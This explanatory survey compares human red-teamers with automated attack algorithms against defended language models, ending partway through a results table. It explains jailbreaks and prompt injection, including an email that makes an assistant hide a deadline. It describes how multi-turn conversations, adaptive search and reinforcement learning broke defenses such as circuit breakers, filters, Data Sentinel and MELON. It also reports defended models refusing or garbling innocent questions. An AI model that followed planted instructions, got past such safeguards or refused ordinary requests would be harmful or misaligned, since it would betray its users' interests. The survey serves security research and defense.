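# Automated attacks and human red-teamers against defended language models

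## Human red-teamers, attack algorithms and defended models

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or biological weapons. They also try to stop the models from following hostile instructions hidden in emails or web pages. To test these protections, developers attack their own systems and ask outsiders to do the same, a practice called red teaming.

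A human red-teamer writes a message, reads the reply and tries something else. Attack programs produce and test attempts without a person writing each one. Skilled people are expensive, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues argued in *HarmBench* (2024), a standard collection of harmful requests for testing models, that manual work cannot cover the full range of situations a model might face. Programs scale much better, so anyone deciding whether a system is safe to release wants to know whether a model that withstands programs would also withstand people.

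Two prominent results seem to conflict on whether human or automated attackers succeed more often. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested experienced red-teamers and six published algorithms against defended models, which have added protection such as special training, a protective prompt or a separate filter. On three of the defenses, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six algorithms combined. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described an attacker model that found working attacks against the company's GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

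The studies had different winners, but they also tested different attacks and algorithms. The people in 2024 held conversations to draw out forbidden content, while the attackers in 2026 wrote text for a model to encounter while working. The 2024 algorithms were off-the-shelf, whereas OpenAI used about as much computation on its attacker as on some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from raw text).

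### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by the user that gets a model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material the model reads, in order to make the model act against its user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections hurt particular people by leaking their private data, changing their files or sending messages in their name.

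*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, which appears to be marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a summary that looks normal and misses the deadline.

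The literature does not keep the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" distinct. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) use "direct prompt injection" for a user's message that overrides the instructions of the business running the service, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. They reserve "indirect" for text from outsiders. Direct prompt injection is closer to a jailbreak because the attacker is the user, although the broken rule need not involve dangerous content.

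### Where a defense sits

The easiest place to add a defense is the prompt, the text that the developer sends with every request. One prompt-based defense, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, so that the original task comes last in the input. Another, Spotlighting, marks the untrusted material, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Neither method requires changing the model.

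Developers can also train a model to resist attacks. They collect attacks, add examples of the right response and adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. How well this works depends largely on where the attacks come from. Nasr and colleagues recall that in image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed as soon as attackers changed their approach. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave real protection, and then only against the types of attack the search covered.

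A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a safeguard classifier, a separate and often small model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks what it scores as harmful. These filters are easy to add, but stricter settings also block more innocent requests. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a jailbroken model may also evade an output filter by encoding its answer in a form the filter does not recognize.

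Some defenses don't fit neatly into any of these places. MELON, for example, runs the model twice on the same material, once with the user's real request and once with a neutral instruction to summarize it. If both runs take the same action, such as sending a particular email, the instruction for it probably came from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. The method relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

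Commercial services usually combine several layers of defense, so it matters whether a test targets the model alone or the whole product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one of their evaluations overstates what real attackers could achieve, because it left out the protections around the model.

### Automated attacks

The simplest automated test replays a static set, a list of attack texts that worked on some earlier model. This test takes few resources and is the same every time, but it favors defenses that developers have tuned to the list. Nasr and colleagues found that Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but more than 95% of the attacks that a search program developed against each defense. Attacks designed or tuned against a particular defense are called adaptive.

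Gradient search, borrowed from research on images, needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and internal values. The program computes how small changes to the input would shift the model's output. It uses this to alter a short string of text attached to a harmful request, piece by piece, until the model complies. GCG, the best-known method, tunes 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The resulting strings often look like gibberish. Attackers without access to a model's weights can develop a string on an open model and hope that it also works on their target.

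Other programs need only black-box access, in which the attacker sees a system's outputs and perhaps the probabilities attached to them. In methods such as PAIR, one language model writes an attack, reads the target's answer and revises the attack. With a fixed query budget (the number of tries allowed against the target), Wallace and colleagues' attacker model succeeded more often by using feedback to revise one attack than by making unconnected attempts.

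Evolutionary search keeps a population of attack texts, scores them, discards the weak ones and produces variations of the rest. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used, a language model suggests the variations. Against filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score, so it could detect progress even while the filter still blocked the attack.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker model receives a reward after each attempt based on how well the attack worked, and training adjusts its weights to make successful approaches more likely. OpenAI trained such an attacker to test its Atlas browser agent, and compares this process to how adaptive human attackers try strategies and build on what succeeds. GPT-Red is also trained with reinforcement learning, but the defending models train at the same time.

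Nasr and colleagues describe most of these methods as versions of one loop in which the attacker proposes some attacks, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates the way it proposes more. Human red-teamers go through the same loop, but their attacks seemed more varied, at least in the early years. OpenAI observed that earlier automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work.

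### Human attackers

Developers hire experts individually or through specialist firms. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who are good at attacking models from people who know a subject, such as the scientists who examined how far OpenAI's o1 models could help develop biological experiments. Red-teamers do not always have both skills. Most of those in the 2024 study had tested at least three leading language models before release, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

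Bounty hunters work independently and earn money for the flaws they report. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week bounty program on prompt injection that Reflection co-sponsors with other developers. Participants attack the deployed versions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

Contests attract more people. The prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran on the platform of the security company Gray Swan drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan has repeated it several times since. Entry was open, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. Their experience varied widely, and a few skilled entrants had an outsized influence on the results. The human success rate in such a contest is therefore an average over some very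 good attackers and many occasional ones.

### What a success rate counts

Nearly every comparison of people and programs rests on the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for an attack method g, a target model f and a harmful behavior y, as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

The method g supplies N test inputs, x_1 to x_N. The model's answer to x_i, cut off after T tokens, is f_T(x_i). The grader c returns 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The choice of T matters because changing the length of the answers moved success rates by up to 30% with the simple word-matching graders of earlier papers.

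The definition of one attack matters far more. In an invented test, four people each make ten attempts on each of ten scenarios, and 12 of the 400 attempts succeed. Anna breaks three scenarios, Ben two, Carlos two and Dora one. Two scenarios are each broken by two people, so the group breaks six different scenarios.

| Unit of counting | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 12 of 400 | 3% |
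| One person's ten attempts on one scenario | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| One scenario, pooled over all four people | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| One person, over all ten scenarios | 4 of 4 | 100% |

If a program breaks four of the ten scenarios, its 40% success rate is twice the average person's but clearly lower than the four people's pooled rate. Either "better than humans" or "worse than humans" would be an accurate description, depending on which human rate is used.

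Published success rates also depend on the choice of denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5% for the least resistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are about 3% of attempts. However, entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the same successes are nearly 13% of the 67,634 submissions.

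Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how much repetition alone contributes to an attack's success. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. They took the number 392 from an earlier study that allowed its own method 392 answers per request and the rival method, GCG, only one. That study reported success rates of 89% for its method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 50 times each with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another group's comparison had reached 88% on that model,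 though with a different grader.

Graders also make mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes may differ between targets. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the grader mostly raises false alarms on one system and mostly misses real successes on the other. Grader errors can also distort comparisons between attack methods. For example, gibberish attack strings may produce muddled answers that an automatic grader mistakes for compliance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarizes Chouldechova and colleagues as concluding that published success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

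### Why security looks to the strongest attacker

In computer security, a defense has long counted as robust if the strongest attackers, with plenty of computing power, cannot reliably get past it. Nasr and colleagues cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing in 1883, for the related assumption that the adversary knows how the system works. Attackers look for a method that works, and once one exists others can copy it, so an average over weak attempts is irrelevant. Even a thousand failed attacks don't show that a defense is robust, because a single adaptive attack could still get through and show that it is breakable.

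The strongest-attacker standard is demanding, and it does not measure how much an attack costs or how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they still call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues present their results as an upper bound, because their entrants could read the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to find that out first. For a developer worried about a determined expert, though, the standard is hard to avoid, and under it the performance of the average person or program matters little.

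The strongest kind of attacker has varied by field. In image recognition, researchers soon learned that the best way to attack a defense was with an algorithm. Barely visible changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it, and simple programs that need little computation find such changes far more reliably than any human could.

In conventional security, by contrast, attackers use software tools all the time, but new ideas come mainly from people. The exceptions are tasks that reduce to search, such as guessing passwords or fuzzing (feeding a program many malformed inputs until it crashes).

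Researchers first tried attacking language models with the methods they had used on image models, which worked poorly. Unlike a pixel, a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, and replacing one may change the model's behavior a great deal or not at all, so gradient methods have little to guide them. Experts working by trial and error routinely outdid the automated attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing a language model's defenses had more in common with computer security than with image attacks, and that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones "at this moment in time". Nine months later, OpenAI published GPT-Red's 84% result. Its developers say in a footnote that this doesn't make the program better than people in general, since people may come up with scenarios or classes of attack that it never considered.

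## Expert red-teamers against defenses that automated attacks could not break

Much of the case for human red-teamers comes from an experiment that Li and colleagues published in August 2024. The team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing and employs professional red-teamers. Several research groups had recently introduced defenses that kept the success rates of automated attacks in single digits. Li and colleagues thought this evidence was weak because the automated attacks sent only one message each, whereas a determined user can keep talking to a chatbot.

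The study covered four defenses, all versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. To keep the comparison even, it excluded any defense whose developers had trained the model against one particular attack.

### The four defenses

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced Representation Rerouting (RR), which changes the internal values, or representations, that a model computes as it produces text. They collected examples of harmful answers and examples of ordinary conversations and refusals. Then they adjusted a copy of the model to minimize

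L = c_s · max(0, cos(h_s, h′_s)) + c_r · ‖h_r − h′_r‖

Here h_s and h′_s are the original model's and the copy's representations of a harmful text, and h_r and h′_r are their representations of an ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the copy's representation of harmful text away from the original's. The distance term keeps the copy's representation of ordinary text close to the original's. During training, the weight c_s falls from α to α/2 while c_r rises from 0 to α/2. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its output often turns into gibberish.

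Zou and colleagues expected RR to stop attacks they had never seen. They reasoned that a harmful answer depends on the same representation whatever attack produced it, so a developer would only have to cover the harmful outputs, not every input that might lead to them. Their own tests seemed to support this. Averaged over ten test conditions, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 3.8% on the RR version. In one of these conditions, jailbreaks that people had written earlier worked 8.3% of the time on the original model and never on the RR version.

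CYGNET, a proprietary model from Gray Swan, combines circuit breakers (the family of methods that includes RR) with other ways of controlling representations. It did even better in the same tests, averaging 0.8%.

The other two defenses came from different groups. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal values during training in ways that favor harmful output, and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. DERTA trains the model to switch to a refusal at any point in an answer. Ordinary refusal training mostly covers the first few words of an answer, so a model that has already started to comply tends to continue.

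### People, algorithms and graders

The targets were 240 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. Misinformation, general illegal activity and cybercrime each account for a little over 50, and chemical and biological harms account for 42. The rest involve harassment or fall into a small miscellaneous group.

Li and colleagues kept at least six red-teamers on each defense, though the team changed over time. Up to three people worked independently to elicit each behavior, and each had up to 30 minutes, so the total human effort against one defense was at most 360 hours. The red-teamers had black-box access and could send as many messages as time allowed.

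The team ran six published automated attacks at their default settings, without tuning them to the defenses. Besides GCG and PAIR, these were AutoPrompt, which searches with gradients as GCG does; AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, which produce variations on existing attack texts; and ZeroShot, in which a language model writes attacks without feedback. All six delivered their attack in a single message.

Both sides got pooled scores, one over the people assigned to a behavior and the other over the six algorithms.

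Human reviewers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the responses. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o read the responses first and flagged 464 as harmful. A human reviewer then checked these, and an attack counted only if the reviewer agreed. The check was needed because GPT-4o often flagged incomplete answers, harmful answers on a different subject, and responses that only repeated text from the prompt. GPT-4o seems to have missed very few successful attacks, and reviewers found none in a random sample of 100 responses it had judged harmless.

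Human attacks were graded in the reverse order. Two reviewers had to approve a jailbreak, and GPT-4o could then veto it. GPT-4o vetoed 6% to 12% of the approved jailbreaks, depending on the defense. Li and colleagues kept the veto to get a conservative estimate, so the grading probably made the gap between people and algorithms look smaller than it was.

### The results

The table gives the share of the 240 behaviors that attackers broke on each defense.

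| Defense | People (up to three per behavior) | Six algorithms combined | Best single algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0%, from the defense's own paper | 0.0% |

Human red-teamers did better than the automated attacks on every defense. They broke 124 of the 240 behaviors on RR, 181 on LAT, 211 on DERTA and 169 on CYGNET. Of their successful attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. The rest used a single message, the same format the automated attacks used.

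DERTA was the only defense on which the algorithms came near the human red-teamers, and much of the algorithms' success there came from pooling their results. No single algorithm broke more than 35.0% of the behaviors, but together they broke 68.3%, so they must have succeeded on quite different behaviors.

The ranking of the defenses also depends on the attacker. CYGNET looks like the strongest of the four against automated attacks, but human red-teamers broke 45 more behaviors on CYGNET than on RR.

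Li and colleagues advise against directly comparing the human and automated rates on CYGNET, because they took the automated figure of 0.0% from Zou and colleagues instead of running the algorithms themselves. Zou and colleagues had not tried AutoPrompt, GPTFuzzer or ZeroShot on CYGNET, and may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

However, the reversal between CYGNET and RR does not depend on combining results from the two papers. Zou and colleagues ran the same attacks on both models, and CYGNET did at least as well as RR against every one. RR's results were also similar in both papers. GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time in Zou and colleagues' test and 2.9% in the later one, while PAIR succeeded 7.5% and 5.4% of the time. Scale's team therefore does not seem to have run unusually weak versions of the algorithms.

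For CYGNET, Li and colleagues counted only the 169 behaviors that people broke before the circuit breaker detected harmful content. Gray Swan's chat page ends the conversation at that point, but the programming interface that the red-teamers used let them continue. Counting the 17 behaviors they broke afterwards would raise the human success rate to 77.5%.

The three defenses that Scale's team tested with both automated attacks and human red-teamers ranked in the same order both times, but the gaps between them were very different. The automated attacks broke only four more behaviors on LAT than on RR, which makes the two defenses look practically equal, but human red-teamers broke 57 more on LAT.

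Practice may explain some of this. In a survey, the red-teamers compared each model with the ones they had attacked before, and their comments suggest that they attacked RR early, CYGNET after DERTA, and LAT after CYGNET. One had found a trick that worked very well on LAT but couldn't say whether it would have worked on CYGNET, because they hadn't thought of it when they attacked CYGNET. RR may therefore have done well partly because the team had less practice when they attacked it. Practice can't explain all of it, because people did best against DERTA, which they attacked before CYGNET and LAT.

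The 30-minute time limit probably mattered too. One red-teamer estimated that breaking CYGNET took 10 to 15 minutes longer than breaking DERTA, so some attempts on CYGNET may have run out of time.

### What the defenses were like to use

The survey was optional and only a few people answered each question, but their remarks describe what the models were like to use, which the success rates don't measure. RR responded to certain words with gibberish, and the red-teamer then had to start again or return to an earlier point in the conversation. This could happen with innocent questions too. One person reported asking what doctors do and getting an answer that turned into gibberish when it reached a word like "disease". LAT cut answers short and then refused to continue, even on harmless topics, whereas red-teamers could usually persuade DERTA to continue. Another red-teamer wrote that all the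 models were too safe, and that as a customer they would look for something else.

This seems to conflict with the defense's own figures. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, Zou and colleagues had measured 8.00 for RR and 8.05 for the original model. Both accounts could be true if few benchmark questions come close to the forbidden subjects, since the red-teamers worked only near them. The comments also suggest why attack success rate alone can make a defense look better than it is. A model that breaks down whenever a disease is mentioned will resist many attacks, but it will also fail many students who need help with homework.

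### Recovering knowledge that a model was meant to have lost

Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that jailbreaks cannot extract it. They used RMU, which pushes the model's representations of hazardous material toward a fixed random direction. Its developers had applied it to a different model, so the team repeated the procedure on Llama-3-8B. Afterwards the model did worse on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology but kept most of its general knowledge.

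Red-teamers then spent 240 hours trying to get correct answers to 43 biosecurity questions from the model. They succeeded on 11 more questions than the combined automated attacks did, a difference of 25.6 percentage points.

With so few questions, a single success changes the rate by over two points. The red-teamers also spent more than five and a half hours per question on average, compared with at most 90 minutes per HarmBench behavior in the main test. Still, a few successes are enough to damage the claim that unlearning removes knowledge. Refusals can be useful even if they sometimes fail, but if people can extract an answer from an unlearned model, the knowledge was still there, and the drop in multiple-choice scores overstated how much was removed.

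### What the comparison can bear

Li and colleagues wrote that readers should not take their results as "a declaration that human red teaming is superior", because the people and the algorithms worked under different conditions. The people could hold long conversations with the model but saw only its outputs. The algorithms could send only one message, though some of them could see the model's internal values. People were limited by time, and algorithms by the number of steps or amount of computing power. Human red-teaming also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

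Other features of the design probably understate what people can do. A real attacker usually wants help with a few harmful tasks rather than 240, and can spend far longer than half an hour on each or recruit others. However, the red-teamers varied in skill, and someone with no experience would presumably have done worse.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that several conditions changed at once. The human red-teamers held conversations and adapted to each model, while the automated attacks used single messages and default settings. The experiment shows that the four defenses were much weaker than their automated scores implied, but it can't show which of these differences explains the human red-teamers' greater success. Later experiments have varied the number of turns and the tuning of the algorithms separately.

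*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks in long dialogues, cites the 2024 experiment as demonstrating that skilled people exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that single-turn automation does not reproduce. The claim has to be limited to single-turn automation because the experiment included no program that could hold a conversation.

### Reusing the human conversations

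Scale AI released a collection of the successful attacks as *Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks* (MHJ, 2024). It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 messages from the red-teamers, sorted into seven tactics. Before release, the team deleted the models' answers and removed many behaviors related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The release also includes the weights of the unlearned model, so other researchers can repeat that test.

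Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, sent the 537 conversations unchanged to four other models. The attacks succeeded on 67.0% of tries against Llama-3-70B, 71.5% against GPT-4o, 80.1% against Mistral 7B and 88.5% against GPT-4o mini. These attacks were static, since the red-teamers had not written their messages for these models, but most still worked. Anyone can therefore reuse what an expert produced in half an hour.

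The conversations behind these numbers had all succeeded against some model already, so they are a selection of the best attempts. Ha and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if an automatic grader gave it at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold they chose because it best matched the judgments of two experts. If only answers with a perfect score count, the rates fall to between 13.6% and 39.3%.

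The same team condensed each conversation into a single message, using three different sets of fixed formatting rules. Counting the best of the three results for each conversation, they reported success rates from 70.6% to 95.9%, higher than the original conversations on all four models. On Llama-3-70B, each format alone did worse than the conversations, so the advantage came entirely from having three tries. On GPT-4o, one format alone reached 85.8%, more than 14 points above the original conversations.

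Some later work reuses the collection. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025), which automates the search for such formats, drew on 496 of the human conversations, which made up 0.2% of a pool of 268,403.

### Automated conversations against the same defense

In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested that future work could explore automated multi-turn attacks. *X-Teaming* (2025) describes a group of cooperating language models that plan an attack, carry it out over a conversation and check the outcome. It reports a success rate of 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model reputed to be nearly immune to single-turn attacks. By 2026 there were enough automated multi-turn attack programs for *MT-JailBench* to break them down into interchangeable components, such as the strategy, the method of revising messages and the rule for when to retry.

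The closest check on the Scale result is a test of RR. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) automated Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous questions and moves gradually toward the harmful request, building on the model's own replies. One language model wrote the messages and another judged the answers. The team chose ten harmful objectives and ran the attack 20 times on each, with up to ten turns per run. It succeeded in 54.2% of runs against RR and 64.2% against the original Llama-3-8B.

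Crescendo's 54.2% is close to the red-teamers' 51.7% only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of behaviors broken, pooling up to three people per behavior, while Crescendo's is the share of runs that succeeded, on a much smaller set of objectives. When its runs are pooled by objective, the program broke all ten at least once.

The judge model's verdicts also didn't always match the team's own criteria, and some runs appear to be missing from the count. With 20 runs per objective, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not. The published percentages fit 83 successes in 153 runs, which would leave out 47 of the 200. Even if all 47 failed, the rate would be 41.5%, about five times what Scale's six single-message algorithms achieved together on RR. So a program could get past this defense once it could hold a conversation.

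Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked for the reason in the model's representations. They carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand, then fed the final harmful answer from each back to the model with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. A small classifier, which was 99.9% accurate on unseen single-turn examples, judged whether the answer's representation resembled harmful or harmless text. As they included more of the conversation, the classifier labeled less of the same answer as harmful. The drop was usually sharp after they added one earlier exchange, although one of the five attacks didn't follow this pattern. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the classifier again labeled far more of the answer as harmful.

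This undermines the reasoning behind RR. Zou and colleagues had assumed that a harmful answer has the same representation however an attacker obtains it, but here the representation of identical words depended on what came before them. A defense that reacts to the representations of harmful single-turn answers can therefore miss the same answer at the end of a gradual conversation.

The attack generally still worked when Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message, and their classifier's readings hardly changed. This is consistent with Ha and colleagues' success with condensed conversations, and it suggests that the accumulated context matters more than the exchange of messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness, and they studied only the RR defense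 and the Crescendo attack.

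## Contest entrants and a search algorithm on the same 29 scenarios

Scale's team ran its six algorithms at default settings, so the experiment didn't show how well an algorithm would do if it were tailored to a particular defense. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each of 12 recent defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They also held a public contest in which people attacked some of the same defenses, which let them compare the entrants with a search algorithm on 29 shared scenarios.

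The paper by Nasr and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer-security conference, in August 2026. The figures below are from the preprint. Some may have changed in the conference version, but probably not by much, because the symposium no longer offered major revisions and allowed at most two weeks of "shepherding", in which a reviewer oversees final corrections (USENIX, *Announcement and Call for Papers*, 2026).

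### Fitting an attack to each defense

Every attack in the study was a version of the same loop of proposing, scoring and revising texts. The researchers picked the version they thought most likely to work. They used evolutionary search on eight defenses and reinforcement learning on the other four, and also tried a gradient attack on one of those four.

In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model sends a text to the defended system, receives the reply and a score, and tries again. Each session lasts five rounds, and the best score counts. The program runs 32 sessions for each target and uses the results to adjust the attacker model's weights. Against one defense, Data Sentinel, the attacker's first attempts all failed. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of how the defense works.

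The search algorithm groups its past attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best of each type. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes new attempts based on a selection of these and their results. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's output, because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The algorithm could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

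Scores like these can be misleading. StruQ is a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in its data, and the test was whether an attacker could make the defended model print a chosen phrase. The attacker model learned that repeating a string many times made the defended model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but showed nothing about the defense, so the researchers checked all successful attacks by hand.

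The table gives the results. Most of them count the share of scenarios or harmful behaviors that the attack broke.

| Defense | How it works | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
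| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model's representations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
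| MELON | Hidden second run | Search | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the method |

The attack success rate was 100% against Circuit Breakers, which belongs to the family of defenses that had limited six untuned algorithms to 8.3% in Scale's experiment. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

### Why the defenses fell

The two prompting defenses against injection remind the model of the user's task, because they assume that planted text distracts the model from it. Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the task does not help against these attacks, because the model treats the malicious action as part of the task. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defenses and the kinds that worked without them.

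The trained defenses had learned from collections of attacks made with simple rules and optimization. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in most of its attempts against them by imitating the format of the system operator's instructions.

Filters failed because many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notes about a policy or a log entry and did not openly try to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email. The researchers report that stacking several filters did not solve the problem either.

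Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has presumably taken control of it. The attacker model learned to redefine the user's task without making the separate model fail this test. For example, if the user asked whether a message was positive or negative, the planted text could change the question to whether the message was spam, while keeping the form of the answer. The target then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model.

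The search program broke MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing about its hidden second run, in which the model is only asked to summarize. It happened to find texts that triggered the action only in the real run. When the researchers gave it a full description of the defense, it soon wrote texts whose effect changed when the task was a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues consider a defense insecure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day, and they give it no credit for requiring that much computation. They therefore did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break.

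The researchers also left out "plan-then-execute" defenses, in which an agent chooses its actions before reading any untrusted material, because planted text cannot change an existing plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Still, the 12 defenses that were broken all leave the agent free to act on what it reads.

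### The underlying model mattered more than most defenses

For the eight defenses they attacked with search, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces. Each scenario pairs an ordinary user request with a harmful action that planted text is meant to cause. The researchers used 80 scenarios involving office work, travel and Slack messages, and left out the banking ones, which they considered less realistic.

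Nasr and colleagues tested most of the defenses on four models, and attack success depended heavily on the model. With no added defense, the search program broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama-3.3 70B in every scenario and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 75%. With defenses added, its success rate against GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with the Protect AI filter. The headline figures above 90% therefore come mostly from the other models. The researchers expect that running several searches in parallel would also break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios, but they did not test this.

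A developer who had tested GPT-5 Mini with only the benchmark's static attack would have seen a 0% success rate with every defense and with no defense.

The filters that resisted attacks best also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard or Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harmed usefulness, but PromptGuard had little effect in their own results. Gemini completed 72% of tasks with it, and GPT-5 Mini completed slightly more than it did without a filter.

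### A contest with hidden defenses

The study tested human attackers in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The top scorer won $8,000 and the seventh won $250. Each challenge used an AgentDojo scenario. A participant saw the user's request and the harmful action, wrote a text to plant in the material the agent would read, and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as they happened. Software checked whether the attack had worked, and human judges ruled on appeals where the check had gone wrong.

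Participants did not know which model they faced, because the organizers replaced the model names with pseudonyms. They also did not know whether a defense was running. For each defense, the organizers chose one scenario and posted it twice, once with the defense and once without it as a baseline.

A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its token count, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won an extra $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. The organizers wanted people to keep inventing after their first success. Someone who had already broken a challenge therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and many of those presumably failed. As a result, the success rate per submission depends partly on how far people could shorten an attack, as well as on how hard the target was to break.

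To count as a full success in the contest, an attack had to get the agent to perform the harmful action and still finish the user's task. The search program only had to cause the harmful action. Nasr and colleagues used the easier criterion for both the contest entrants and the search program in the main part of the paper.

Contest entrants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They also produced hundreds against the filters, with 123 even in the strictest setting. These counts show that people could break the defenses, but they can't be used to rank them, because the number of people and attempts may have differed for each defense.

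### Who broke more of the 29

The contest and the search algorithm shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of defense, model and task. The scenarios covered every defense the researchers had tested on AgentDojo, and the models included GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants, pooled | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
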